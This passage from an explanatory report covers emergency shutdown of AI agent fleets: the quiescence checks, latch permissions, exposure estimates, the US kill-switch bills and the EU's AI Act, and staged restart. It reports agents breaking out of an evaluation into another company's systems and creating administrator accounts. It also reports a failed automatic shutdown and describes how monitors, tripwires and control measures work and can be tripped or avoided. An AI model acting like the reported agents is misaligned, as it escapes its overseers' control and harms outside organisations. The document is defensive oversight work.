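| 25 seconds | The finance team's system authorises the invoice job again under grant B | The job continues without relying on grant A |

Ten seconds after the trip, the operator could see that the container was dead, that the planner's token no longer worked and that the other company had acknowledged a cancellation request. Even so, without the fence at the payment service, the refund for order 512 would still go through at 20 seconds. MCP and A2A, the common protocols for connecting agents to tools and to one another, both treat cancellation as a request, so an acknowledgement means that the other side has received it or will try to comply.

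Asking each service whether it has any work left can also miss a message in transit, even if every service answers correctly. The queue could report that it was empty just after sending the refund message, and the payment service could report that it had no work just before receiving it. Zhu and Wang therefore give every handover a unique number and require a matching record that the receiver accepted it, refused it or let it expire.

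The invoice job can continue if someone authorises it afresh under grant B, which is sufficient on its own. Changing only the label from A to B would leave the job running under the retired authority. Stopping the invoice worker would be simpler, but it would interrupt the finance team's work. If the job had needed both grants, it would have to end.

The method gives one of three answers. "Quiescent" requires complete evidence that nothing is live. "Not quiescent" means that something is known to be live, such as an unresolved message. "Indeterminate" means that evidence is missing, such as when the other company's service doesn't reply. Waiting longer doesn't change an indeterminate answer to a quiescent one, so an operator who receives it should keep the latch set and look for another way to isolate the service.

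Zhu and Wang prove that the method never gives a false "quiescent" answer if its assumptions hold. They also ran 17 test cases on their own software. In two cases with only a cancellation, a late effect went through after the worker had acknowledged the request. A late effect also went through in the one case with a cut and no fence. In both cases with a cut and a fence, the protected service refused it.

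The tests support the logic of the design, but they used simulated effects on one machine and no outside provider. The design also requires the operator to have a complete list of services that the agents can reach, and each service must be able to install a fence and report what it accepted before then. A laboratory can build this into its own systems, but a company whose agents use dozens of commercial services probably can't, and will receive "indeterminate" for many of them.

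### Coordinated shutdown and an independent check

*Safe AI Evaluation* proposes a less formal method for test environments. The environment records every task that agents start, delegate or schedule, along with the permissions involved. During a shutdown, a controller uses these records to find related work, cancel running and waiting tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. It also disables saved instructions and configuration changes that could restart the work. If other agents have already acted on those instructions, the controller may have to stop them too.

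The shutdown covers agents that support an evaluation as well as those being tested. An agent that only prepares tasks or reviews results can also misbehave, and it may have broader permissions than the agents being tested.

Some jobs start when an agent's signal disappears, so stopping the agent triggers them unless they are disabled first. If the operator has a tested list of these jobs, disabling them adds perhaps a second to the stop. Searching for them without a list can take several minutes, and freezing the container in the meantime doesn't help because a frozen agent sends no signal either. When agents are causing active harm and there is no list, it is usually less risky to kill them immediately and deal with whatever starts.

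A separate verifier then checks for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access. Its criteria and records must be inaccessible to both the agents and the shutdown software. Otherwise a fault in the shutdown software, such as an incomplete list of tasks, could make that software's own report look correct. The verifier uses different evidence, for instance by trying to use a revoked credential instead of reading a log entry about its revocation. It also records anything it couldn't establish.

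Such checks are feasible even for very capable agents because checking a narrow condition is often easier than solving the agent's task. For example, a program can check whether a process is still running without understanding the cyberattack it's part of. Some of the leftovers in the table are harder to check. Deciding whether a paragraph in shared memory would lead a later agent to resume the work requires judgement, and probably a person.

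Verification should follow an urgent stop and never delay it. It also depends on complete records. Without them, the controller can't tell affected work from healthy work and has to stop more than necessary. *Safe AI Evaluation* presents these as design patterns without measurements, so it is unknown how quickly or completely such a shutdown works in a large system.

### Effects that a stop cannot undo

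Neither a fence nor a gate can undo an effect that has already happened. In the running example's slow stop, the fleet made up to 201 external writes after the trip, in addition to those it made before. The operator needs a list of these writes and their results, which a gate's log or the database's own audit records can also provide.

If an agent's container stopped before the reply to a request arrived, the request may or may not have succeeded. For a payment, the operator should look up the result at the payment service before refunding or retrying it, because refunding a payment that never happened or repeating one that succeeded would create a new error.

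Some actions also happen in stages. A payment service may reserve money on a customer's card and collect it later. Khan points out that a gate can stop the collection but leaves the reservation in place, so someone still has to release it.

The operator can compensate for an effect that has a practical opposite, for example by issuing a refund or restoring an old customer record. After 201 bad writes, restoring a full backup of the database would also erase correct changes that staff made since the backup. Reversing the writes one at a time is slower but safer, although a person must decide what to do when someone has since edited the same record.

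Undoing or offsetting what the agents did (compensation) also has effects. Zhu and Wang treat it as separate work with its own authorisation. It shouldn't run under the authority the operator has just retired, and having the stopped agents clean up would defeat the purpose of stopping them.

Many effects cannot be reversed. Nobody can unsend an e-mail, make a recipient forget disclosed data, or reliably repair another organisation's system from outside. In these cases, the operator can only tell the people affected what happened and when, so that they can protect themselves. It cannot do this until it knows what its agents did. OpenAI informed the Australian government about the health-services portal 84 days after the intrusion.

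## Who may trip the switch, and how quickly does it take effect?

Stopping agents cannot undo what they have already done, so the damage depends on how soon someone trips the switch. Operators can shorten that time by allowing many people to stop the agents. Restarting them should be harder, because a mistaken restart may let dangerous agents run again, whereas a mistaken stop usually wastes only time and computing.

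### Who may stop the agents and who may restore them

Anyone standing next to a machine can press its emergency stop, but only the people responsible for the machine may put it back into service. An agent system can have the same asymmetry in its permissions, for example like this:

| Action | Who may take it | Approval needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Stop one run | The person who started it, on-call staff or an automatic monitor | None |
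| Stop one workload type | On-call, security and safety staff, or a monitor with a well-tested rule | None |
| Stop the whole fleet | On-call, security and safety staff | None |
| Clear the latch | A few named people | Agreement of two of them, after the required checks |

People who can stop a workload should not need permission from the team that owns it, because that team has a reason to let its work finish. A senior person can review the stop afterwards.

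Staff also need to know that the decision is theirs. After the July incident, OpenAI concluded that new kinds of agent behaviour don't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. When behaviour doesn't fit, each team may assume that another will decide. The company planned to specify which teams must take part in a response and who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve restoration.

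### Proving that a stop order is genuine

The latch store has to check that a stop order comes from someone authorized to give it. The easiest way to make this safe is to issue separate credentials for tripping and clearing. A thief with a trip credential can interrupt the service but can't start an agent, so the operator can give this credential to many people. Each order should also carry a digital signature and a unique number, so nobody can stop the system again by resending an old order.

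Clearing the latch needs stronger protection than tripping the switch. OpenAI's models created 22 administrator accounts in July, so an administrator account alone should not be enough to restart agents. A physical security key that a person has to touch is much harder for an agent to obtain. Requiring a key slows clearing, which is rarely a problem, but requiring one to trip the switch can let agents do more damage before they stop. If finding a key and logging in takes 20 seconds, the fleet in the running example makes another 120 external writes. On-call staff could avoid this delay by staying logged in to a console that can only trip the switch.

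Most companies use one login system for nearly everything, and it may be unavailable when they need to stop their agents. The agents may have overloaded or compromised it, or the responders may have revoked so many credentials that they locked themselves out. The operator therefore needs an emergency, or break-glass, account that works without the normal login system. Its keys can be stored in sealed envelopes at two sites, and any use of the account should alert the whole response team.

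The console and its network connection must also be independent of the systems the agents use. If the console can't reach the latch store, responders can still cut power to the hosts through the hosts' separate management controllers.

### Records and unwanted trips

The latch's log already records each trip and clearance. It should also include the scope of the stop, the reason for it and the times of the main steps, from the first alert to when the last container stopped. Without those times, the operator can't tell which step was slow. Decisions not to stop should be logged too. When OpenAI's on-call staff advised on June 27 that the evaluation could continue, a written reason would have let later responders check that advice.

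A confirmation screen that shows the scope and the number of affected runs prevents most accidental trips. It should require one click, not a typed phrase or a second person. Managers who punish people for false alarms can also slow the response, because staff who fear blame will wait for more evidence.

Malicious trips are harder to prevent. An attacker with a stolen trip credential could stop the service again each time the operator restores it. The operator should revoke that credential and leave the switch working for everyone else. An attacker could also trigger an automatic monitor, for instance by putting text on a web page that leads agents to behave suspiciously. Allowing the monitor to stop only the affected runs limits what the attacker gains.

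### How many effects occur before the stop works

The operator can estimate the exposure, meaning the number of effects between the onset of unwanted activity and the end of the last container:

```
effects after onset = effect rate
                      × (detection + decision + propagation + termination time)
```

Detection ends when someone or something raises an alert, and decision ends when a person or rule trips the switch. Propagation is the time the order takes to reach every launcher and host, and termination is the time the containers take to stop. Suppose that in the running example, with its 6 writes a second, detection takes 120 seconds, decision 600, propagation 5 and termination 30.

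| Step | Seconds | External writes |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 120 | 720 |
| Decision | 600 | 3,600 |
| Propagation | 5 | 30 |
| Termination | 30 | 180 |
| Total | 755 | 4,530 |

Instant propagation and termination would save only 210 writes. Cutting the decision from ten minutes to one would save 3,240. An operator with a ten-minute decision therefore gains far more from clear authority and good alerts than from a faster reaper. (The 210 writes are slightly more than the 201 in the reaper's timetable, because this formula assumes that all 60 containers keep working for the full 35 seconds.)

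The estimate assumes a constant rate of effects. If the rate instead started at 6 writes a second and doubled every five minutes, as it might if agents kept starting helpers, the total would be about 12,300 writes, and the one-minute decision would prevent about 10,600 of them. But if the worst effect, such as the theft of a password, happens in the first few seconds, a faster decision can't prevent it.

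The formula also includes harmless effects. If only one container is faulty, it makes about 76 of the 4,530 writes, and the rest are ordinary work. Unless the switch can stop only the faulty run, the operator has to weigh those 76 writes against interrupting 59 healthy runs.

Faster termination saves only a little time, and only if the stop works. Termination takes 30 seconds in the table, but it took more than two hours when OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September. An operator should make termination reliable before making it a few seconds faster.

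### OpenAI's rules after the break-in

OpenAI's August technical report sets out rules that mainly shorten the time it takes to detect a problem and decide how to respond. The rules rely on chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software checks an agent's written reasoning and actions for signs of deception, sabotage or attempts to get around security. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of discovering concerning activity. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment.

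Under the next rule, OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The rule might not have changed the June 27 decision, because it covers alerts from chain-of-thought monitors and the alert in that case came from a network security tool.

If a notification and the decision that follows each take the full 30 minutes, agents can work for an hour before anyone has to pause them. The fleet in the running example would make 21,600 external writes in that time. An hour is much shorter than OpenAI's response time on July 19, when more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first stop, but it is far too long for agents that write to a customer database.

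OpenAI was also working on two tools in August. One would terminate an evaluation if the people it had paged did not respond within a short period. The other would let responders halt evaluations across the company by workload, agent or evaluation type, so they could stop a whole category without finding every run first.

OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed on September 20, so the company had some form of it in use by then. The alert that day was well within the 30-minute goal. OpenAI said in October that it had improved its shutdown systems, so the September failure is weak evidence about how quickly they work now.

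### Automatic trips and human decisions

An automatic trip removes most of the decision time. If a rule tripped the switch as soon as the alert arrived, the exposure in the running example would fall from 4,530 writes to 930. A rule also works at night, and nobody has to find out which team is responsible first.

The main drawback of letting a monitor trip the switch automatically is false alarms. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one run in 1,000. With 30 launches a minute, it raises a false alarm about every 33 minutes of operation. If each alarm stops the whole fleet for ten minutes, the service is down 23% of the time, and each stop also ends 60 runs. A person who can dismiss false alarms prevents these stops, but someone who dismisses dozens of alarms a day may well dismiss a real one.

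People can also consider what a run is meant to do, which a simple rule does not. ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so a rule that reacts to any attack would stop nearly every run. A rule is more reliable if it reacts to something that no legitimate run would do, such as using a decoy password or connecting to a forbidden address. OpenAI said in August that it was adding "deception-based tripwires", which presumably include such decoys.

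Stopping healthy work can also be dangerous, for instance if an agent is partway through changing the settings of a power network. In such cases, a monitor should trip the switch only if a replacement is ready.

Supporters of automatic trips can reply that most of this disruption comes from stopping too much. If the same inaccurate monitor stops only the run it flags, the operator loses one run in 1,000 and the service stays up. This is a good argument for stopping single runs automatically, but narrow stops can miss agents that have already acted on faulty output, as Zhan and colleagues found in their smart-home test.

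An operator can combine the two approaches. Suppose an alert points to a workload type that runs in 20 of the 60 containers. An automatic trip stops those 20 immediately, which reduces their writes from 1,510 to 310. A person then decides within ten minutes whether to stop the other 40. If the fault has spread to them, they will make 3,020 writes before they end, so the person still has a reason to decide quickly.

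Another compromise is to trip the switch automatically unless a person objects in time. OpenAI's planned termination after an unanswered page works roughly like this. In the running example, a one-minute limit would cap the exposure at 1,290 writes, even if nobody responded. Anyone who objects should have to give a reason, because otherwise dismissing the alert becomes a habit.

Technology leaders disagree about this too. FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supports switches under human control, while the company's co-founder Bill Gates considers a kill switch "not enough" and prefers continuous automated monitoring. An operator needs both, because monitoring speeds up detection and the switch stops the activity.

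### The AI Kill Switch Act

No US federal law yet requires a kill switch for AI agents, but several bills would. The *AI Kill Switch Act* goes furthest on shutdown. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the US House on July 23, 2026. It covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices. The bill applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

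The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days after enactment to issue rules. They would require each company to be able to:

- stop inference on the system;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk;
- shut the system down.

The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or moving dependent services to a backup. It would have to consider the risk that a measure disrupts critical infrastructure.

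The secretary of homeland security could order a company to take such steps after determining that there had been a "covered incident". Such incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitor, loss of control, and unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The secretary would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the company would carry out the order itself, and the government would have no direct access to its servers.

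After an order, the company would have to act "as soon as practicable" to preserve the model weights and operating records, notify users and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance, for example through an audit or inspection. Violations of the act could cost up to $2 million a day, and those of the emergency provisions up to $20 million a day.

The appeal rules make an order easier to issue than to remove. A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would remain in force in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no test for lifting one.

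The capabilities the bill requires are incomplete for agent systems because they refer to inference and user access, but not to queued jobs, running containers or credentials. A company could stop inference while scripts its agents had started continued to run. The department could address this in its rules or in the voluntary shutdown standards it would have to publish within 180 days. The bill also sets no maximum time for a stop.

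The bill might not have applied to the incident that prompted it, either. A covered incident must occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face break-in began in an internal test with a model that OpenAI had not released. One could argue that the agents left the test when they entered another company's systems. The bill's definition of red-teaming supports this reading because it requires a controlled environment, but the bill does not define "other structured testing". Even then, the restriction to systems that a company offers to others would remain an obstacle to covering unreleased models.

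Lieu argues that AI now takes actions as well as answering questions, so the government needs clear authority to shut down a dangerous system. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, disagrees in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use the bill to solve such problems immediately, and more likely that officials would misuse it. He also fears a "false baseline of safety", where companies do only the legal minimum.

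Thierer is probably right about speed. An order that needs a formal finding and two consultations will take longer than a company's own decision, so it is useful mainly when a company refuses or fails to act. The duty to maintain a shutdown capability could help sooner, because the company's own staff would use it. His worry about a false baseline is also reasonable, since a company could have all four capabilities and still take hours to stop its agents. That is a better reason to add time limits and tests to the bill than to have no requirement.

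On November 26, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on January 3. He will join the House Democratic leadership in January, which should help him if he has to reintroduce it.

### The Senate bill and the EU's AI Act

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which he said would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch. The companies would decide when to use it, as Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports. Under the House bill, the company would also control the switch, but the government could order the company to use it.

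On September 16, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance his bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, another Republican, objected, warning that the bill's open-ended requirement could apply to search engines and medical software. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The House bill largely avoids this problem with its thresholds for computing and revenue. But a small medical service that relies on a covered model could still lose access to it during a shutdown, so it would need a backup.

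Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected it as a further delay. The objection blocked the shortcut but did not defeat the bill. However, Kennedy told Fox News that his party had "no appetite" to act (*Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’*, 2026). President Trump has suggested he would not sign new rules for AI, according to Reuters (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026).

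Another House bill, the Frontier Act, comes closer to addressing the problem that OpenAI had in July. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The secretary could use this power before a company releases a model, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act concerns systems already on offer.

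The European Union has adopted a stop requirement, but it does not apply yet. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can intervene or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure. The system must then halt in a safe state, so ending a process halfway through a critical action may not be enough. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

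These duties would not cover every agent system, because many agents are not high-risk under the act, and the act generally excludes research and testing before a system reaches the market. The duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has moved them to December 2, 2027 for systems that the act classifies by their use, such as recruitment software, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

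## How is service re-armed after containment?

The AI Kill Switch Act contains no test for lifting a shutdown order, so an operator needs its own procedure for returning to service.

### Four separate acts

The operator has to declare the system quiescent, restart the supporting services, clear the latch and admit work. A single Restore button that does all four is convenient after a false alarm, but each step guards against a different failure.

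| Act | What it establishes | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring the system quiescent | Nothing left from the stopped runs can cause an effect | A leftover helper writes to the database alongside new runs, and nobody can tell whose writes are whose |
| Restarting the supporting services | Credentials, databases, monitors and the reaper work | Runs start and fail, or succeed with nobody able to stop them |
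| Clearing the latch | The control plane may launch runs | Services look healthy but refuse every job, and staff start containers by hand |
| Admitting work | Chosen jobs enter at a chosen rate | Everything that built up during the stop starts at once |

Clearing the latch while services are still disabled doesn't restore service, and it can lose queued work. Suppose an operator re-authorises all 25 queued jobs in the running example while the service that issues credentials is still off. Every run fails when it tries to log in. If the software gives each job three attempts, all 25 jobs use them up in about two and a half minutes, and the queue then looks empty, as if the work were done.

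Running services without a working kill switch is dangerous. Responders may have revoked the credentials the reaper uses to terminate containers along with the agents' own credentials, or rebuilt a host without the check that blocks new runs. Ordinary work still succeeds, so nobody notices the fault until the next emergency. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, similarly warns that in industrial plants, a recovery that bypasses safety controls creates an unacceptable risk even if the systems technically work again.

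The control plane needs an admission limit so that clearing the latch does not automatically admit work. The limit sets how many jobs the control plane accepts per minute and of which types. If the limit is zero when the operator clears the latch, no work enters until someone raises it.

### The US key practices

On October 16, 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten key practices for incidents in which highly capable agents take significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the document uses "super intelligence" (SI) because an executive order requires that term in place of "artificial intelligence". Practice 6 covers shutting down undesired activity, and Practice 7 covers verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume.

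Under Practice 6, according to National Law Review, operators should automatically end the affected runs, pause similar agents, revoke the credentials that the agents accessed and rebuild compromised environments. They should also close routes that could let the activity return, such as hidden communication channels. Clubic reports that the pause on similar agents depends on the incident's severity and lasts while the operator strengthens its protections.

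The Vanguard USA adds that the response practices call for shutdown policies covering control failures and monitor outages as well as unintended activity. An operator therefore needs a rule for stopping agents whose monitor has failed, even if they have done nothing wrong.

Practice 7 sets conditions for the restart. As National Law Review describes them, operators should:

- rebuild from verified copies of the model weights, harness code, container images and tool settings;
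- patch or report the weaknesses that the agents exploited;
- confirm that monitors, logging, network allowlists (lists of permitted outside connections), shutdown mechanisms and permission limits all work;
- check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it;
- document the decision to resume and the risk that remains.

The practices on preparation also recommend that operators start or resume training, evaluation or deployment only if senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk. One risk assessment can cover several runs, so leaders need not approve every launch.

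All ten practices are voluntary, and the document is not legal or compliance guidance. But National Law Review predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for whether an operator acted reasonably.

Critics object mainly to the document's scope. It is primarily for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, although it says the practices may also apply to those that deploy them. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga argues that this scope leaves out the victims. None of the organisations that agents reached in this year's incidents was training or evaluating an agent at the time.

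The definition of an incident also excludes actions caused by prompt injection (hostile instructions in text that an agent reads). One objection is that during an incident, responders often don't know why an agent acted, according to Lebanon24's summary of an article sponsored by the identity-security company BeyondTrust.

Both companies sell security products, so they have an interest in wider guidance. The definition makes little difference to re-arming, because a hijacked agent can leave the same stolen credentials and altered files as one that acted on its own. TechRadar's narrower criticism, that Practice 6.4 asks a laboratory to revoke only the credentials "under the organization's control", is more important. If agents have taken another company's password, only that company can revoke it, so the operator has to warn the company and wait for confirmation before declaring the system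 quiescent.

The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project, has a similar recovery stage. It calls for trusted baselines, new keys and validation before a model returns to service. Its summary of that stage lists tests of robustness, bias, performance and fairness, whereas the US practices also require working shutdown mechanisms. The coalition's tests suit a model that gives bad answers, but they are insufficient for agents that have broken through controls, because a model could pass all of them on a host where the reaper doesn't work.

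MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its general guide to incident response and may add a part on AI misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions.

### Confirming the cause and rebuilding

Before rebuilding, the operator should find out why the agents misbehaved and how to prevent a recurrence. Closing only the known gaps may not be enough, as OpenAI found after resuming cyber evaluations on July 7.

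Responders need to collect evidence before the rebuild destroys it. SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program* lists six kinds of record: the prompt and context, the available tools, the log of actions, the chain of authority, the effects of the agent's output and the configuration. Under the US practices, people should also verify the key facts, with cross-checks by models from a different family, according to National Law Review. Using a different family is sensible because a model from the same family may share the fault it is investigating.

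The operator can then test the fix by replaying the recorded actions in an isolated copy of the repaired system and checking that the controls block them and the monitors raise an alert. A replay is more reliable than giving the model the original task again, since the model may behave differently the second time. But it tests only the route that the agents took in the incident.

If the cause remains unknown, the operator may still be able to restore unrelated work, but should keep the affected workload type stopped.

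The operator then rebuilds the affected hosts and services from clean images, which must date from before the first sign of trouble, not just before the alert. OpenAI's agents, for example, gained administrator access to the package service nine days before the first stop, so any image stored there during that time would be suspect.

An image's name doesn't prove that the image is clean, as the substitute image at OpenAI showed. Its digest, a fingerprint calculated from the image's contents, is better evidence because any change to the image produces a different digest. The operator should compare the digest with one recorded before the incident and stored where agents couldn't change it.

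### Replacing credentials and reviewing stored state

Operators should issue new credentials after the rebuild, because anything still running in the old environment could steal them. Replacing only the credentials found on one host may miss some. Participants in NIST's May workshop warned that isolating a single host may not contain an agent with access to many connected services, ExecutiveGov reports.

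Saul (2026), who manages a customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, recommends listing every service account, key, trusted connection and delegation token before an incident. Responders can then replace credentials as a routine task instead of searching for them while the service is down. In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, Shanti Greene of the software company AnswerRocket recommends a separate key for each agent, which also lets the operator restore agents one at a time. TechRadar's article adds that the operator should review every permission again before turning an agent back on. Otherwise, new keys may restore the excessive access that the old ones had.

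Some keys belong to customers, and only the provider that issued a key can revoke it, at the account holder's request. If customers' keys are exposed, the operator has to ask for new ones and leave those customers' agents off until they reply. According to Lebanon24, a coding service called OpenCode told some users that their keys for outside AI providers had been exposed, and users reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night.

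Stored data needs different treatment depending on whether the operator can replace it:

- **Caches** hold copies that software can fetch again, so the operator can delete them without reviewing them.
- **Agents' memory** may contain useful work. The operator can restore a version from before the incident and have a person review later entries before any agent reads them.
- **Saved run states** should stay out of use, because resuming one may repeat earlier writes or bring back the instructions that caused the trouble.
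- **Changes in other systems** need a separate search. TechRadar's examples include new app permissions, published packages, changes to code repositories, automatic notifications between services and notes for other agents.

If the incident happened during training, the model itself may be part of the problem. The US practices call for "training-safe recovery", which neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes it harder to detect in future. For example, penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it could teach it to avoid the monitor. Returning to a checkpoint from before the incident avoids both effects but loses the training since then.

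### Restoring services from a record

During a stop, the reaper may suspend jobs, reduce a service to zero copies and switch off schedules, while responders block network connections. To reverse these changes correctly, the operator needs to know the previous settings. The trip command should therefore record them somewhere the agents can't reach, and do so in the background so that it doesn't delay the stop.

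| Item | Before the trip | During the stop | What to restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund service | 20 copies | 0 copies | 1 copy at first, then more |
| Nightly mailing | On | Off | Off until its owner approves it |
| Report builder | Suspended for repairs | Suspended | Still suspended |
| Outside connections | 12 permitted addresses | All blocked | 11 addresses, without the one that agents misused |

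Switching everything back on is a mistake because it would run the report builder half-repaired. Someone had suspended it for an unrelated reason before the kill switch was tripped. The record of the old settings is only a starting point, as the last row shows, because those settings may have helped cause the incident.

Security Magazine's *The Long and Winding Road to Cyber Recovery* recommends mapping the dependencies between systems and deciding the restoration order before an incident. For agents, the latch store should come first, then the logs and monitors, then the reaper. The credential issuer, databases and model gateway can follow. The launchers should come last, so that no run can start until the operator can see and stop it.

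### Testing the stop path and completing a safe run

While the latch is still set, staff should try to launch a harmless container on each host and confirm that the host refuses it. They should also run a script that tries to reach a forbidden address. The network should block the attempt, the monitor should raise an alert, and the log should contain both events. If the connection fails but no alert arrives, the monitor is not ready.

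The next test can't run until the latch is cleared, so the operator first sets the admission limit to accept only test jobs and then clears it. One test job then starts on each of the three hosts. Each job only ignores SIGTERM, starts a helper and leaves a simulated database change in a queue. The operator trips the switch and checks that the containers and helpers end, the queued changes never happen and no further job starts.

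The advice in Homeland Security News Wire is to give agents no access to systems until a stop has worked on several of them acting together. Tsipursky recommends checking queued actions, credentials and child tasks independently, because a green light on a dashboard is not enough evidence (*Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*).

The operator can then clear the latch again, while the system still accepts only test work, and complete a safe run. A program should be able to check the result exactly. For instance, the agent could read two numbers from a test customer's record and write their sum to another field. The run should use the same images, gateway and kind of credentials as real work, because a test that bypasses them could pass while every customer's job fails.

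### Admitting work in stages

Operators ordinarily bring systems back in stages after a cyberattack (NIST, 2016). Agencies from the United States and four allied countries recommend a similar approach to adopting agents, starting with clearly defined, low-risk tasks and expanding incrementally, according to Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*. The same approach suits a restart, when the operator has recent evidence that something can go wrong.

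Restoring service in smaller stages limits the damage if the fault returns. The table is based on the assumption that a second stop would take 755 seconds from the start of the fault, as in the earlier estimate.

| Stage | Work admitted | Containers | External writes before the stop is complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easily reversed changes, each checked by a person | 1 | About 76 |
| 2 | Routine changes | 6 | 453 |
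| 3 | All unaffected workload types | 20 | 1,510 |
| 4 | Normal service | 60 | 4,530 |

Before starting the first stage, the operator should write a rule for when to stop service again. The rule could require a stop if any run contacts a forbidden address, the monitor sends no data for 60 seconds, or writes reach twice the normal rate for that stage. If the original fault returns, the operator must resume looking for the cause, because repeating the same restart would repeat the exposure.

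Staged admission is good at finding broken services and faults that return quickly, but it can easily miss rare faults. Lebanon24 reports that one laboratory disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations. At that rate, 1,000 runs have only about a 4% chance of including an incident. For a 95% chance, the operator would need about 70,000 runs, which would take 39 hours at the full rate of 30 launches a minute. A first day without incidents is therefore weak evidence that the cause is gone, so the operator still needs to run the replay.

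### What to do with the 25 queued jobs

The 25 jobs in the running example still carry epoch 7. The trip raised the epoch to 8 and the test of the stop path raised it to 9, so none of them can launch. While the latch is set, staff can copy the list of jobs and decide what to do with each. Suppose they find the following:

| Jobs | Situation | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | An agent put them in the queue | Discard them; a person can submit any that are needed |
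| 3 | They are out of date, or the customer has submitted them again | Discard them and tell the submitter |
| 12 | They never started, and their submitters still want them | Re-authorise them |
| 6 | They are retries, and the first attempt began before the trip | Find out what the first attempt did |

The six retries are the most dangerous jobs in the queue because their first attempts may have changed something. Staff check the result of each first attempt at the service that received the request. Two jobs had finished, so staff close them. Three had no effect and can run again. The last is a refund, and the payment service can't yet confirm whether it went through, so that job waits. Across the whole queue, the operator re-authorises 15 jobs, discards seven, closes two and holds one.

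The 15 jobs must enter through the normal admission step after the final clearance so they receive epoch 9. If staff had re-authorised them before the test trip, the jobs would have carried epoch 8 and failed the launch check.

A re-authorised job gets a new epoch but must keep the key from its first attempt, such as the order number, so that it can't pay the same refund twice. Khan's gate might miss a duplicate refund because it also checks which run an effect belongs to, and a re-authorised job starts as a new run. So the payment service has to check the key itself.

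The 60 runs that the reaper killed need the same review. They are more likely than the queued jobs to have left work half done, since each was writing every 10 seconds. The operator should check those writes before repeating any work.

Fifteen jobs are too many for the first stage, although 60 containers could handle them easily. At the normal rate, they would all launch within 30 seconds if there were room. A limit of one launch a minute spreads them over 15 minutes and gives staff time to check each result. The jobs for which delay is most harmful should go first, as long as they are safe enough for that stage.

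The larger surge comes from work that the latch turned away. If 24 new jobs arrive each minute during a six-hour stop, the system refuses 8,640. If the customers' software resubmits them all when service returns, and the fleet can launch 30 runs a minute, new jobs still use 24 of those launches. That leaves six a minute for the backlog, which takes 24 hours to clear. Programs that submit jobs should wait a random and increasing time between attempts, and customers should be able to cancel requests they no longer need. Empty caches can also cause a surge, because every new run downloads the same files. One run can fill the cache before the others start.

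### Who may re-arm the system

The person who clears the latch should not be the person who wants the work resumed. A team with a deadline has an incentive to accept a weak explanation of what went wrong. But that team also tends to know the system best, and an outsider may be unable to judge the repair. A safety officer who loses nothing by waiting may keep asking for more tests indefinitely.

A practical compromise is for the team to prepare the evidence and someone outside its management line to decide by an agreed time. If that person doesn't answer, the decision should go to a senior manager while the latch stays set. In a small company without a separate safety team, the approver should at least be someone other than the engineer who made the repair.

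Leadership approval makes a senior person responsible for the remaining risk, but it isn't an independent check, since a laboratory's leaders may be the people who most want training to resume. The US practices partly address this by recommending that outside auditors assess the operator's controls and monitoring. Before restarting after a serious incident, the operator could ask such an auditor to repeat the replay and the stop-path test.

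Organisations can easily overlook the restart when they assign responsibilities. In the sample table in the Coalition for Secure AI framework, an engineer is responsible for taking a model offline and the incident commander is accountable for it, but no row covers returning the model to service. An operator that adopts the table should add a row for this step.

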